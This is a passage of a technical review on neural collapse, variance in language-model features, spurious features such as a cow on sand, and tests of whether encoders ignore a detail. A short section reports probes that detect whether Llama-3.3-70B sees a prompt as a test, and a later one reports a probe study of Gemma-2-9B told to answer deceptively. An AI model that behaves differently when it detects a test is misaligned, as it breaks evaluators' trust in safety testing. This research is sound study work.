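The correlation with validation loss could reflect model size, since larger models are better at most things. To check this, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the random order of their training data. Within-class variability accounted for 19% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.0485). This is weak evidence, because they tested seven measures, and at least one result near the usual 0.05 threshold would often arise by chance. The evidence was much stronger for evenly spread class means and for agreement with the nearest-mean rule, each of which accounted for about 49% of the variation.

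The measure of variability also depends on the scale of the features. Wu and Papyan divide the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, instead of the square, to give more weight to classes that are easily confused. If an encoder multiplies all its features by 10, the variance grows 100 times and the fourth power of the distance grows 10,000 times. The measure then falls to a hundredth of its value, although the clusters are just as spread out relative to the distance between them. In their models, the class means grew longer with width and training, so part of the reported fall in variability may come from larger features.

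A withdrawn earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) used the same kind of measure and reported a misleading 145-fold improvement in within-category variance with model size. The larger number of features in the largest model accounted for a factor of 64. With ordinary CDNV, which does not depend on scale, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Nobody appears to have recalculated the TinyStories results with ordinary CDNV, so it is unclear how much of their trend would remain.

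### Where the variance goes

Abrahao avoids the problem by measuring shares of the total variance. The method groups contexts by their next token, then groups tokens with similar mean features into ten categories. The total variance is the sum of three parts: the spread of contexts around their token's mean, of token means around their category's mean, and of category means around the overall mean.

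Abrahao applied this to 14 pretrained models from three families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using features from the second-to-last layer. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Context within a token | Token within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
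| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the models, context within a token accounted for 79–91% of the variance and broad categories for only 4–12%. GPT-2 XL was the exception, with 69% and 28%. Abrahao regards it as degenerate because its category means lie almost on one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and changed little when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000.

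The categories have limited meaning, because the clustering algorithm divides any elongated cloud of points into groups. Random clouds with the same covariance produced groups almost as distinct as the real ones. The overall division of variance does not depend on these categories, since grouping tokens by part of speech gave a similar result.

### Why context requires spread

Abrahao argues that the share within tokens is large because the features have to vary with context for the model to predict correctly, not because training stopped before collapse was complete. Suppose a category contains only "cow" and "camel", and let q(h) be the probability that the model gives to "cow" when the next token is one of the two. A readout with fixed weights can express a general preference for "cow", but q can depend on the context only if the features h do.

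Abrahao turns this into a lower bound on D, the average squared distance of the category's features from their mean:

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here q̄ is the average of q, and I is the information, in nats, that the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next. R is the greatest length allowed for the difference between their readout weight vectors. The proof has three steps:

1. If the context is informative, q must vary. Its variance is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
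2. The model computes q by passing a linear function of the features through a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. The variance of the linear function must therefore be at least 16 times the variance of q.
3. The variance of the linear function is at most R²D, so D must be large enough to produce it.

Suppose half of the contexts describe farms, with q = 0.9, and half describe deserts, with q = 0.1. Then q̄ = 0.5 and I is about 0.37 nats, so D must be at least 1.47/R². The smallest spread that produces these probabilities is 4.83/R². One in ten of the contexts followed by "cow" describes a desert, so the features of this one token lie at two points. Of the spread, 36% lies within the two tokens and the rest between them.

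The bound is an obstacle to exact collapse, but "forbidden" overstates the proof because the bound does not depend on the distance between categories. If training moved the categories ten times further apart and changed nothing else, the ordinary CDNV between them would fall to a hundredth of its value without violating the bound. A category can therefore have an extremely low CDNV and still contain the spread that its predictions need.

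The proof is also limited to categories with two tokens. Abrahao conjectures a similar bound for larger categories, but expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for those with about 500 tokens. A bound that weak would rule out little more than a spread of exactly zero.

### Which part of the spread follows the information

To test the argument on larger categories, Abrahao estimated how much the context reveals about which token is chosen within each category. The means of a category's tokens tended to be further apart when the context revealed more. This correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, and it was between 0.58 and 0.85 in the 12 combinations that used more than ten categories.

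Both quantities come from the same model, so they might be two descriptions of the same thing. Abrahao therefore used the information estimates from one model to predict the spread in another, with parts of speech as categories. This worked for all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76. In another test, on 286 pairs of tokens, the spread along the direction that separates the two tokens always exceeded its proved minimum. A theorem guarantees this, so the result is not very informative. However, the median spread was 21 times the minimum, which shows that the bound is far from predicting the size of the spread.

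These correlations concern the spread between token means, which makes up only 4–13% of the total variance. The much larger spread within tokens did not follow the information at all. The two-token bound does not require this spread either, because if every context determined the next token, each token's features could collapse to their own point and the category would still have enough spread to satisfy the bound. Abrahao calls the spread within tokens stored context, which is plausible because the features have to set probabilities for the whole vocabulary. But the measurements do not show what most of that variance encodes or how much of it the model needs.

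### An average angle that proves little

Abrahao also shows that some evidence for the symmetric arrangement of class means is worthless. Take K vectors and subtract their average from each, so that the new vectors v_k add up to zero. Then

0 = ‖Σ v_k‖² = Σ ‖v_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} ⟨v_j, v_k⟩

If K centred vectors all have the same length, the average cosine between two of them is exactly −1/(K − 1), whether or not they form a simplex. For example, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a square. Two of their six pairs have a cosine of −1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron.

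Evidence for a simplex therefore has to show that every pair of class means has nearly the same cosine. Abrahao's earlier version relied only on the average cosine. Wu and Papyan also measured how much the cosines vary and found that the variation grew in larger models, so this problem does not affect their conclusion that the class means do not form a simplex.

### Whether the two studies conflict

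Both studies find that language models do not collapse completely. Their results seem to conflict on the effect of model size, since variability fell in larger models in one study, but its share of the variance showed no consistent trend in the other. The measures could explain this, because only Wu and Papyan's depends on the scale of the features. Their average also counts every pair of tokens equally, so rare tokens have a large influence, while Abrahao weights tokens by frequency.

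The two studies also use different models and texts. TinyStories has a vocabulary of around 1,500 simple words, while Abrahao tested models on Wikipedia articles. Most of the models trained on TinyStories were also smaller than those Abrahao examined. Small models learning simple stories may become more collapsed as they grow, while larger models of ordinary text do not. Applying one scale-free measure to both sets of models would show whether the results really conflict.

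### How the geometry changes during training

Image classifiers generally become more collapsed late in training, but the pattern in language models is less regular. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories started at about 3% and jumped between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six sizes that Abrahao tracked, it later rose again 1.5- to 1.8-fold, but in Pythia-1B it kept declining overall.

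Abrahao then fixed four criteria in advance and tested them on OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family. Three of the four held. The share of variance between categories was 20.1% after about a billion tokens of training, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The early jump resembles the early fall in rank in VGG-19, which happened within 75 steps. But the VGG's rank stayed low until the end of training, while in the language models much of the variance shifted back to context.

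*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions in which features spread. In Pythia and OLMo models, effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. This is roughly the reverse of Abrahao's pattern, as one would expect if a few directions that separate categories dominate whenever rank is low. That connection is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet compared the two sets of phases on the same checkpoints.

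While the rank was growing, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later compression. Yet Pythia-1B needed information in low-variance directions, so the gain does not show that compression only removes distractions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about the level of guessing among four answers. Removing the highest-variance directions instead made little difference.

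Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model in which some classes were more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. When they removed either condition, the features only spread out and levelled off. This supports the view that compression depends on the data and the set-up, though a linear model leaves out most of what a transformer does.

Training after pretraining can raise or lower the effective rank of a model's representations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, effective rank rose during training on example answers and human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more maths problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Here, the drop in rank came with more reliable but less varied answers.

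### Whether language models have a tunnel

These results do not establish that the models have a tunnel. Most come from the last layer or the one before it, so they do not show whether middle layers serve other tasks better than final ones. Li and colleagues also found their three phases in intermediate layers, which suggests that compression over training happens earlier in the network too. But layers can go through the same phases and still differ in how compressed they are.

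Wu and Papyan mention an older study in which the variance of word features within classes grew with depth relative to the variance between classes. This is some evidence against a tunnel, but the study did not subtract the overall mean from the features, so its figures are not comparable with the usual measures of collapse.

The large number of classes in language models also makes the kind of tunnel seen in image classifiers less likely. In VGG-19's tunnel, the rank of the features fell to roughly the number of classes. A TinyStories model with 29,233 classes has at most 1,024 feature dimensions, so by the same rule its features could still use every dimension. The final layers of a language model might still be worse for other tasks because they specialise in choosing the next token. But they would form a tunnel only if they also added little to next-token prediction, which cannot be shown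 by comparing middle and final layers on other tasks.

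## Whether the variation removed is the irrelevant variation

Training on labels removes variation that does not help a network predict the labels of its training images. In photos of animals, this includes a background that varies independently of the animal, but not a spurious feature, which helps predict the training labels even though a person would also call it irrelevant.

### A cow on sand

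Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows standing on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Distance and trees often obscure the animal, so its visible shape indicates the right species in only 90% of photographs. Within each class, shape and background vary independently.

The best predictor combines the evidence from both. Let s be 1 for a cow-like shape and −1 for a camel-like one, and let n be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The log-odds that the animal is a cow are

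h = s ln(0.90/0.10) + n ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.20s + 2.94n

A cow-shaped animal on sand scores about −0.75, which corresponds to a 32% chance that it is a cow. The best possible predictor for this training set therefore classifies it as a camel, and gets every cow on sand wrong even though it is right 95% of the time.

Suppose h is the encoder's only feature. The class means lie at about ±4.41 and the variance within each class is 3.39, so the CDNV is 0.044. If someone photographs the same animals on each background equally often, the CDNV rises to 0.84, although the encoder has not changed. A larger network could also memorise the few training cows that stand on sand and move them to the cow mean. Its training features could then collapse completely while new cows on sand still landed nearer to the camels.

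If the visible shape always identifies the animal, the background adds no information once the shape is known, so the best predictor can ignore it. A real network may still use the background, because training on limited data may not find the best predictor.

### The geometric blind spot theorem

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Necessary Geometric Blind Spot*, claims that any encoder that minimises a supervised loss must stay sensitive to nuisances that correlate with the label. The full proof covers a simple model in which the label is a number:

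y = ⟨w_s, s⟩ + ρ⟨w_n, n⟩ + ε

Here s is the signal, n is the nuisance and ε is random error. The entries of s and n are independent Gaussians with variance 1, w_s and w_n have length 1, and ρ > 0 sets how strongly the nuisance predicts the label. The network minimises the expected squared error and can represent the best predictor. Its readout amplifies a change in the features by at most a factor of L.

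Now add Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The theorem gives a minimum for the average squared distance that the features move, which is approximately

σ²ρ²/L²

The proof has three steps:

1. The best predictor is ⟨w_s, s⟩ + ρ⟨w_n, n⟩, so moving the nuisance by one unit along w_n changes the output by ρ.
2. The readout amplifies changes by at most L, so the features must move at an average rate of at least ρ/L along that direction.
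3. Noise in that direction therefore contributes at least σ²ρ²/L² to the squared movement, and noise in other directions can only add to it.

For ρ = 0.2, L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.0004. More data or a larger network can't lower it, because the best predictor stays the same.

### What the theorem adds

The theorem adds little to the observation that networks use whatever helps them predict. Its first step shows that the best output depends on the nuisance. The remaining steps quantify the fact that in any network, the output can't change unless the features do.

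The same proof also applies to the signal, with 1 in place of ρ, so the only mathematical difference between n and the signal in this model is that n is weaker. It is a nuisance only because a person has decided that it should not count.

Like Σ_W, the minimum depends on the scale of the features. Halving the features and doubling the readout's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doubles L and cuts the minimum to a quarter. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, makes the general point that labels constrain the whole predictor but need not determine how it divides into an encoder and a readout.

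Most importantly, the theorem covers only nuisances that still help predict the label once the signal is known. An earlier version of Rajput's paper defined nuisances as variables that add no information about the label once the signal is known. But the best predictor can ignore such variables, so the first step of the proof fails under that definition. The revised version restricts the theorem to the kind of nuisance the proof uses. The theorem therefore applies to cases like the partly hidden cows, but not to photographs in which the animal's shape determines the label. The revised version also describes the extension to cross-entropy and other losses as qualitative.

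In this model, ignoring the nuisance increases the expected squared error by exactly ρ². As long as using the background reduces error on the training data, ordinary training does not favor ignoring it.

### The proposed repair

Rajput proposes adding a matching term to the loss:

‖h(x) − h(x + δ)‖²

where δ is random Gaussian noise. For small noise, this penalises the encoder's sensitivity equally in every input direction. Rajput presents Gaussian noise as the only kind with this property, but the proof depends only on the noise's covariance. Adding or subtracting σ at random for each pixel would work too.

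An equal penalty does not target the nuisance. In the linear model, let a be the predictor's slope along the signal and b its slope along the nuisance, and fix L at 1. Apart from a constant, the repaired network minimises

(1 − a)² + (ρ − b)² + λ(a² + b²)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = ρ/(1 + λ). Both slopes shrink by the same factor, so the predictor relies on the nuisance in the same proportion as before. Rajput's calculation of the repair's cost instead assumes that the repair removes the nuisance.

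To remove the nuisance selectively, a designer has to know which inputs carry it. For example, Rajput's experiment predicted properties of molecules, many of which depend on the positions of the atoms. With noise on the positions, the repaired network had an average error of 45.34. With noise on other features of the atoms, the error was 22.02, slightly better than the 23.66 of ordinary training.

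In the main image experiment, Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The Trajectory Deviation Index (TDI) in the table is the average feature-space distance between two images of the same class, divided by the average distance between class means. Noisy accuracy is the accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

| Training | TDI | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
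|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.093 | 70.38% | 51.79% |
| With noisy copies | 1.074 | 80.27% | 74.40% |
| With noisy copies and the matching term | 0.904 | 80.51% | 74.16% |

The matching term tightened the classes, but nearly all the gain in accuracy came without it. These figures come from one random seed.

Rajput also found that adversarial training reduced the encoder's overall sensitivity from 34.58 to 2.99 but raised TDI to 1.353, and treats this as a confirmed prediction of the theory. But the theorem sets a minimum for sensitivity, not for TDI, so the rise in TDI does not test it. Rajput estimated nuisance directions from the gradients of the loss rather than measuring sensitivity to a named nuisance, and the strongest direction accounted for only 1.5% of the features' movement under noise.

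In the earlier version, Rajput claims that larger language models have a worse blind spot. The evidence is the ratio of how far features move between paraphrases to how far they move between sentences that are not paraphrases. It fell from 0.860 in a model with 66 million parameters to 0.742 in one with 340 million. But a lower ratio looks like an improvement, and Rajput's own repair also lowered it.

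### Bias without collapse

Neural collapse may seem to explain why classifiers rely on spurious features. If most training images of waterbirds show water, the class mean mostly reflects birds on water. A readout fitted to collapsed features would align with that mean and misclassify a waterbird on land.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested this explanation on four standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the background predicts whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In CelebA, gender predicts whether a person has blond hair. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic identities predict whether a comment is toxic, and in MultiNLI, negation words predict that one sentence contradicts another. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language encoder, on the two text datasets.

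NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. On all four datasets, its training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other. The study found no strong evidence of collapse during standard training on any of them.

The measurement has two weaknesses. The ResNet-50 had 100,352 features, or 2,048 channels times 49 image positions, so the researchers seem to have measured the features before the network averages them over positions. The averaged features that reach the readout could be more collapsed. The researchers also estimated NC1 from only three or ten random vectors. With two classes, NC1 depends on a single direction, and by a standard variance formula an estimate from ten Gaussian vectors has a typical error of at least 45%. Neither weakness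 is evidence that the features did collapse.

Explanations that attribute bias to collapse therefore lack support on the datasets researchers most often use to study bias. Collapse could still add to bias in networks that train for much longer. Earlier work cited by the study found mixed results, with collapse producing less biased representations in one case and less separable groups in another.

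The researchers divided each dataset into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and measured accuracy on the worst group. They then froze the encoder, retrained only the readout on held-out data and varied how many examples came from the small groups. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced across groups than the original training data.

The cow example shows why this can work. Suppose the encoder stores shape and background as separate features, s and n. On balanced data, the background no longer predicts the animal, so a retrained readout gives it no weight and classifies 90% of cows on sand correctly, up from none. Accuracy on the original mix of images falls from 95% to 90%. Retraining could not remove the background's influence if the encoder had only the combined feature h, because a cow-shaped animal on sand would still score lower than a camel-shaped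 animal on grass.

So when balanced retraining succeeds, the encoder must have kept the useful distinction at least partly separate from the spurious one. The bias was largely in how the readout weighted the two. The networks in the study started from pretrained weights, which may have supplied both kinds of feature. According to the study, it is still an open question why ordinary training learns both.

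### Losing distinctions that matter

Compression can also remove variation that a later task needs. Unsupervised contrastive learning, such as SimCLR, gives similar features to altered copies of one image, and the supervised version extends this to all images with the same label.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 with supervised contrastive learning on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. During training, they fitted linear probes for the 100 original classes and tested them on new images. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. For a few classes, such as roads and rockets, accuracy reached a high level and later fell substantially.

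At the end, the probe was right 26.11% of the time. Each superclass contains five classes, so a probe that could identify only the superclass would reach at most 20%. Some of the finer information therefore survived, but far less than in the CIFAR-10 experiment with merged labels. The two experiments differ in their loss, their dataset and the similarity of the merged classes, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

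Xue and colleagues analyse a linear encoder to find out why the distinctions disappear. Each image in their model combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. Every encoder that minimises the supervised loss gives all training images of a class the same features, but some of these encoders still distinguish fluffy dogs from other dogs almost perfectly in new images. They can use the noise in each training image to cancel the difference in fluffiness, which reappears in new images because their noise is different.

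Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights does lose the subclass distinction. The loss alone therefore does not determine whether the distinction disappears for new images. Xue and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions makes it disappear. Adding some of the unsupervised loss raised the probe's accuracy from 26.11% to 41.37%.

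The unsupervised loss has the opposite problem, because it rewards whatever distinguishes one image from another, relevant or not. Xue and colleagues prove that when there are too few features to represent everything, the smallest-weight solution keeps the properties that vary most. So if the background varies more than the animal, the encoder can represent the background and not the animal.

They tested this by adding a few random bits to each image as an extra channel. The bits were unrelated to the content but were the same in altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-100, a very narrow network reached 23.53% accuracy on the superclasses, while one 32 times as wide reached 57.40%. On MNIST digits with random bits, adding the supervised loss raised accuracy from 61.21% to 79.37%. Here the training objective favoured the meaningless bits over the content of the image.

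### Inputs that only a network treats as equal

A network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with invertible networks, which lose no information about their input. Only a few directions in such a network affect the class scores. The paper combines the values in those directions from one image with the remaining values from another, then runs the network backwards to produce a new image. If the first image is a cow and the second a camel, the new image can look like a camel to a person but get the same class scores as the cow.

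This is functional invariance to what the classifier should detect. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. If grass and a patch of brown hide suffice on the training images, the network gains little from also using the animal's shape.

Later work found that protecting a network against one kind of error can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered their class according to human judges. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations often kept their original answer, so they were ignoring relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones.

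Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison with people to many networks for vision and hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. For a natural image or sound, they synthesised another input, which they call a model metamer, that produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. If a network discarded only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the original.

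People often could not recognise metamers from late layers at all, whether the network was supervised or unsupervised. Changes such as adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did. Other networks also tended to have trouble with the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network and not required by the task.

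These results count against the idea that later layers converge on the variation people consider relevant. However, metamers look nothing like ordinary photographs, so they don't show how often a network confuses natural images that people can tell apart.

### Whether a prompt looks like a test

A language model should behave the same way whether a prompt comes from a safety test or a real user. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts the model might receive in real use.

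Training on next-token prediction favors keeping this information. For example, a text that looks like an exam question is more likely than a casual message to continue with a lettered answer. The exam format therefore helps the model predict the next token, even though a developer would want the model to behave the same way with or without it.

Test prompts and real prompts also differ in format, topic and wording, so a probe may detect those differences rather than a general representation of being tested. A cue that a probe can detect also need not affect the model's answers, as with the background in the first cow and camel example.

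## How to test whether an encoder ignores a given detail

A developer who measures a very low NC1 may conclude that the encoder ignores the background. Collapse supports this conclusion only if four other things are true:

- The background varied within each class during training. If every training cow stood on grass, the cow features can collapse without the network ever having to treat grass and sand alike.
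- The background did not help to predict the label. Otherwise it can become part of the difference between the class means, which collapse preserves.
- The contraction extends to the inputs the network will receive. NC1 on the training images does not establish this even for new photographs from the same source.
- The readout does not amplify the difference that remains.

Counting the training images by animal and background shows whether the background varied and whether it correlated with the label. The other two conditions depend on the trained network, so the developer has to measure them.

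### How large a shift the readout tolerates

Suppose the score for cow exceeds the score for camel by 3, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. If the features shift by δ, the gap between the scores changes by ⟨w_cow − w_camel, δ⟩, which is at most 2‖δ‖ in size. A shift shorter than 1.5 therefore cannot reverse the choice between cow and camel.

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) uses the same distance, the smallest shift of the features that changes the decision to a given class. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) writes it out for a predicted class a and a rival b:

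D = |⟨w_a − w_b, h⟩ + b_a − b_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

The detector averages D over all rival classes. A guarantee needs the smallest D instead, because an average can hide one very close rival.

The limit applies to shifts in every direction, so it is often stricter than necessary. In the first cow and camel example, with readout weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the limit for the average cow is 1, yet moving the cow to sand shifts its features by 4 without changing the answer. Any shift below the limit is guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged, but a larger shift may or may not change it.

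The guarantee also holds only for one readout and one scale of the features. In the encoder that stored the background as ±0.001, moving a cow to sand shifts the features by only 0.002. But if a later module divides every feature by its standard deviation, a common step before fitting a new classifier, the background becomes ±1 and the shift grows to 2. A readout retrained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass could then use the background as easily as the animal, even though the CDNV was low before the rescaling.

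### Pairs that differ only in the detail

The most direct test is to give the network two images of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand, and compare its predictions. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) calls the share of pairs with different predictions the rate of flipped predictions, and measures it by editing hair length in photographs of faces.

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, applied the idea to classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They used a generative model to make 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, keeping the disease and other characteristics fixed. They also trained classifiers on data with most diseased men and most healthy women removed, so that sex predicted the disease.

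On an ordinary test with the original images, the most biased of these classifiers had almost the same loss as the baseline, 0.443 against 0.444. Its average loss on the generated versions was higher, at 0.699 against 0.594 for the baseline.

Flip rates differed less clearly between the classifiers. On X-rays from a second dataset, the baseline changed its answer for 14.3% of the generated versions. The rate was 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The baseline may already have relied on age and sex, or the generator may have altered something else in the images. Regenerating each X-ray with the patient's true age and sex would help distinguish these explanations, because any flips would come from the generator. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their measures depend on how realistic the generator's images are.

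An edit can also change the label by accident. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) generates pairs of face photographs that differ in gender, for a task in which the label is hair colour. When the original person was blond, the editing instructions had to specify the hair colour, or the edit might have changed it.

A network that labels every image "cow" passes every test in which only the background changes. The test set therefore also needs pairs in which the animal changes and the background stays the same, so that the correct label changes.

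### What 300 pairs can show

Suppose the developer tests 300 independent pairs and no answer changes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If one answer had changed, the bound would be about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 pairs with no changes.

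A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million inputs. It also applies only to the distribution of images and changes that the developer sampled, so testing 300 moves from grass to sand doesn't bound the failure rate for moves to snow.

The pairs also have to be independent. Sixteen versions of 19 X-rays make 304 comparisons, but if versions of the same X-ray tend to pass or fail together, those comparisons provide little more information than 19 independent pairs would. With 19 pairs, the bound is 14.6%.

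### Splitting the shift in the features

A pair can keep the same answer while its features move a long way. To find out whether this matters, the developer can split the shift into a part in the directions that the readout uses and a part in the directions that it ignores:

‖δ‖² = ‖δ_used‖² + ‖δ_ignored‖²

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) develops this split for two classes and very small input changes. In one example, the encoder has two features, and the readout uses only the first. At one point away from the decision boundary, a small change to the input moves the features 2.04 times as far, but only 0.42 times as far in the direction the readout uses. The current answer therefore depends on a small part of the encoder's sensitivity.

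A different readout could expose the part of the shift that the present classifier doesn't use. In this example, giving the second feature a weight of 0.1 would change the score's sensitivity by 0.2, almost half of its present value. The whole shift therefore matters to anyone who plans to fit a new readout, even though only the used part matters for the present classifier.

The used part can be small even if the network has not learned to ignore the detail, because most directions have no effect on the answer. With 256 features and ten classes, on average only 9/256, or 3.5%, of a random shift's squared length lies in directions that can change the answer. The share is even smaller in language models. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with four answers, where at most four of several thousand dimensions affect the choice. A test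 should therefore compare the share for the background with the share for random shifts of the same length.

A similar control changed the interpretation of one result in Shu (2026), *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, which edited the background texture in photographs of birds and pets. In a convolutional classifier, features with positive and negative readout weights both responded to the background, and their effects on the score partly cancelled, which may be a mechanism for ignoring backgrounds. In a vision transformer, however, the effects of random changes cancelled about as much as those of texture, so the cancellation there was not specific to the background.

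Relative measures can also improve while the network gets worse. When Shu blurred the pet photographs, the cancellation became stronger, but the background's net effect still grew and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. A test should report the size of the shift the network uses as well as its share of the total shift.

### Probes and their controls

If a probe can tell grass from sand, the features may contain the background, or the probe may be flexible enough to have memorised its examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore introduced a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels from the same features. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*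 (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, still presents control tasks as a safeguard against overrating a probe.

The random labels have to belong to things that appear in both the training and test data. In language, each distinct word gets one random label, so a probe that memorises the label for each word also succeeds on new sentences. If each photograph got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs. A suitable control for the cows might assign a random label to each farm and test the probe on new photographs from the same farms.

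Low selectivity does not always mean a probe is unreliable. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on random labels for words, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real task. Other tests in the paper suggested that this probe depended less on its own learning than the alternatives did. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the features contain no information about the random labels. Features that identify a word also help to predict any label attached to it, even a random one.

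When testing whether an encoder ignores the background, the bigger risk is that the probe misses background information that is still in the features. Control tasks address the opposite risk, that a probe succeeds too easily. One safeguard is to add an artificial signal of known strength to the features, such as ±0.001 along one direction, and check that the probe finds it. If the probe misses this signal, its failure to find the background is little evidence that the encoder ignores it.

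*Readout Representation* (2025) searches for an input whose features match those of the original image, then compares the two inputs, which avoids having to choose a probe for a particular detail. If the original shows a cow on grass and the recovered input does too, the features probably contain the background. But the search can fail to recover a detail that the features do contain. For example, if the features store the background as either +0.001 or −0.001, an input with the wrong background adds only 0.002², or 0.000004, to the squared mismatch, so the search may stop before correcting it.

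### Removing what the probe found

To test whether a detail that a probe detects also affects the network's answer, researchers often remove the direction the probe uses from the features, run the rest of the network on the altered features and count how many answers change.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction from the features can leave the information in place. The experiments used small sequence models that had to track a property of their input, such as whether a string of bits contained an even number of ones. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The features also contained the property in other directions.

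Removing the feature a probe uses to detect the background could make it wrongly appear that the network ignores the background. Suppose an encoder stores the background in two features, and the probe uses only one. If the readout relies on the other, removing the probe's feature leaves the answers the same even though the network uses the background.

Jiang instead removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The damage should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, since any large removal can disrupt a network. In two pretrained models, the full removal reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random removals reduced it by less than 3%. These models needed the property for their task. If the property is a true nuisance, the full removal should do no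 more damage than a random one. Even then, the network might retain information that only a non-linear probe can detect.

An intervention can also remove too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses separate probes to check whether an intervention completely changes the target property and whether it leaves other properties alone. These two aims can conflict when the target is a spurious feature. If the background is encoded partly along the direction that separates cows from camels, removing all of it also removes information about the animal, and that loss may change the answers.

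A probe and a network can use largely different directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the directions by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes along them affected the model's answer. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

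Removing 16 directions that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when the researchers chose the directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The experiment covers one model and one probe, but it gives a good reason not to infer from a probe's weights alone that a detail affects behaviour.

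### Searching for the worst case

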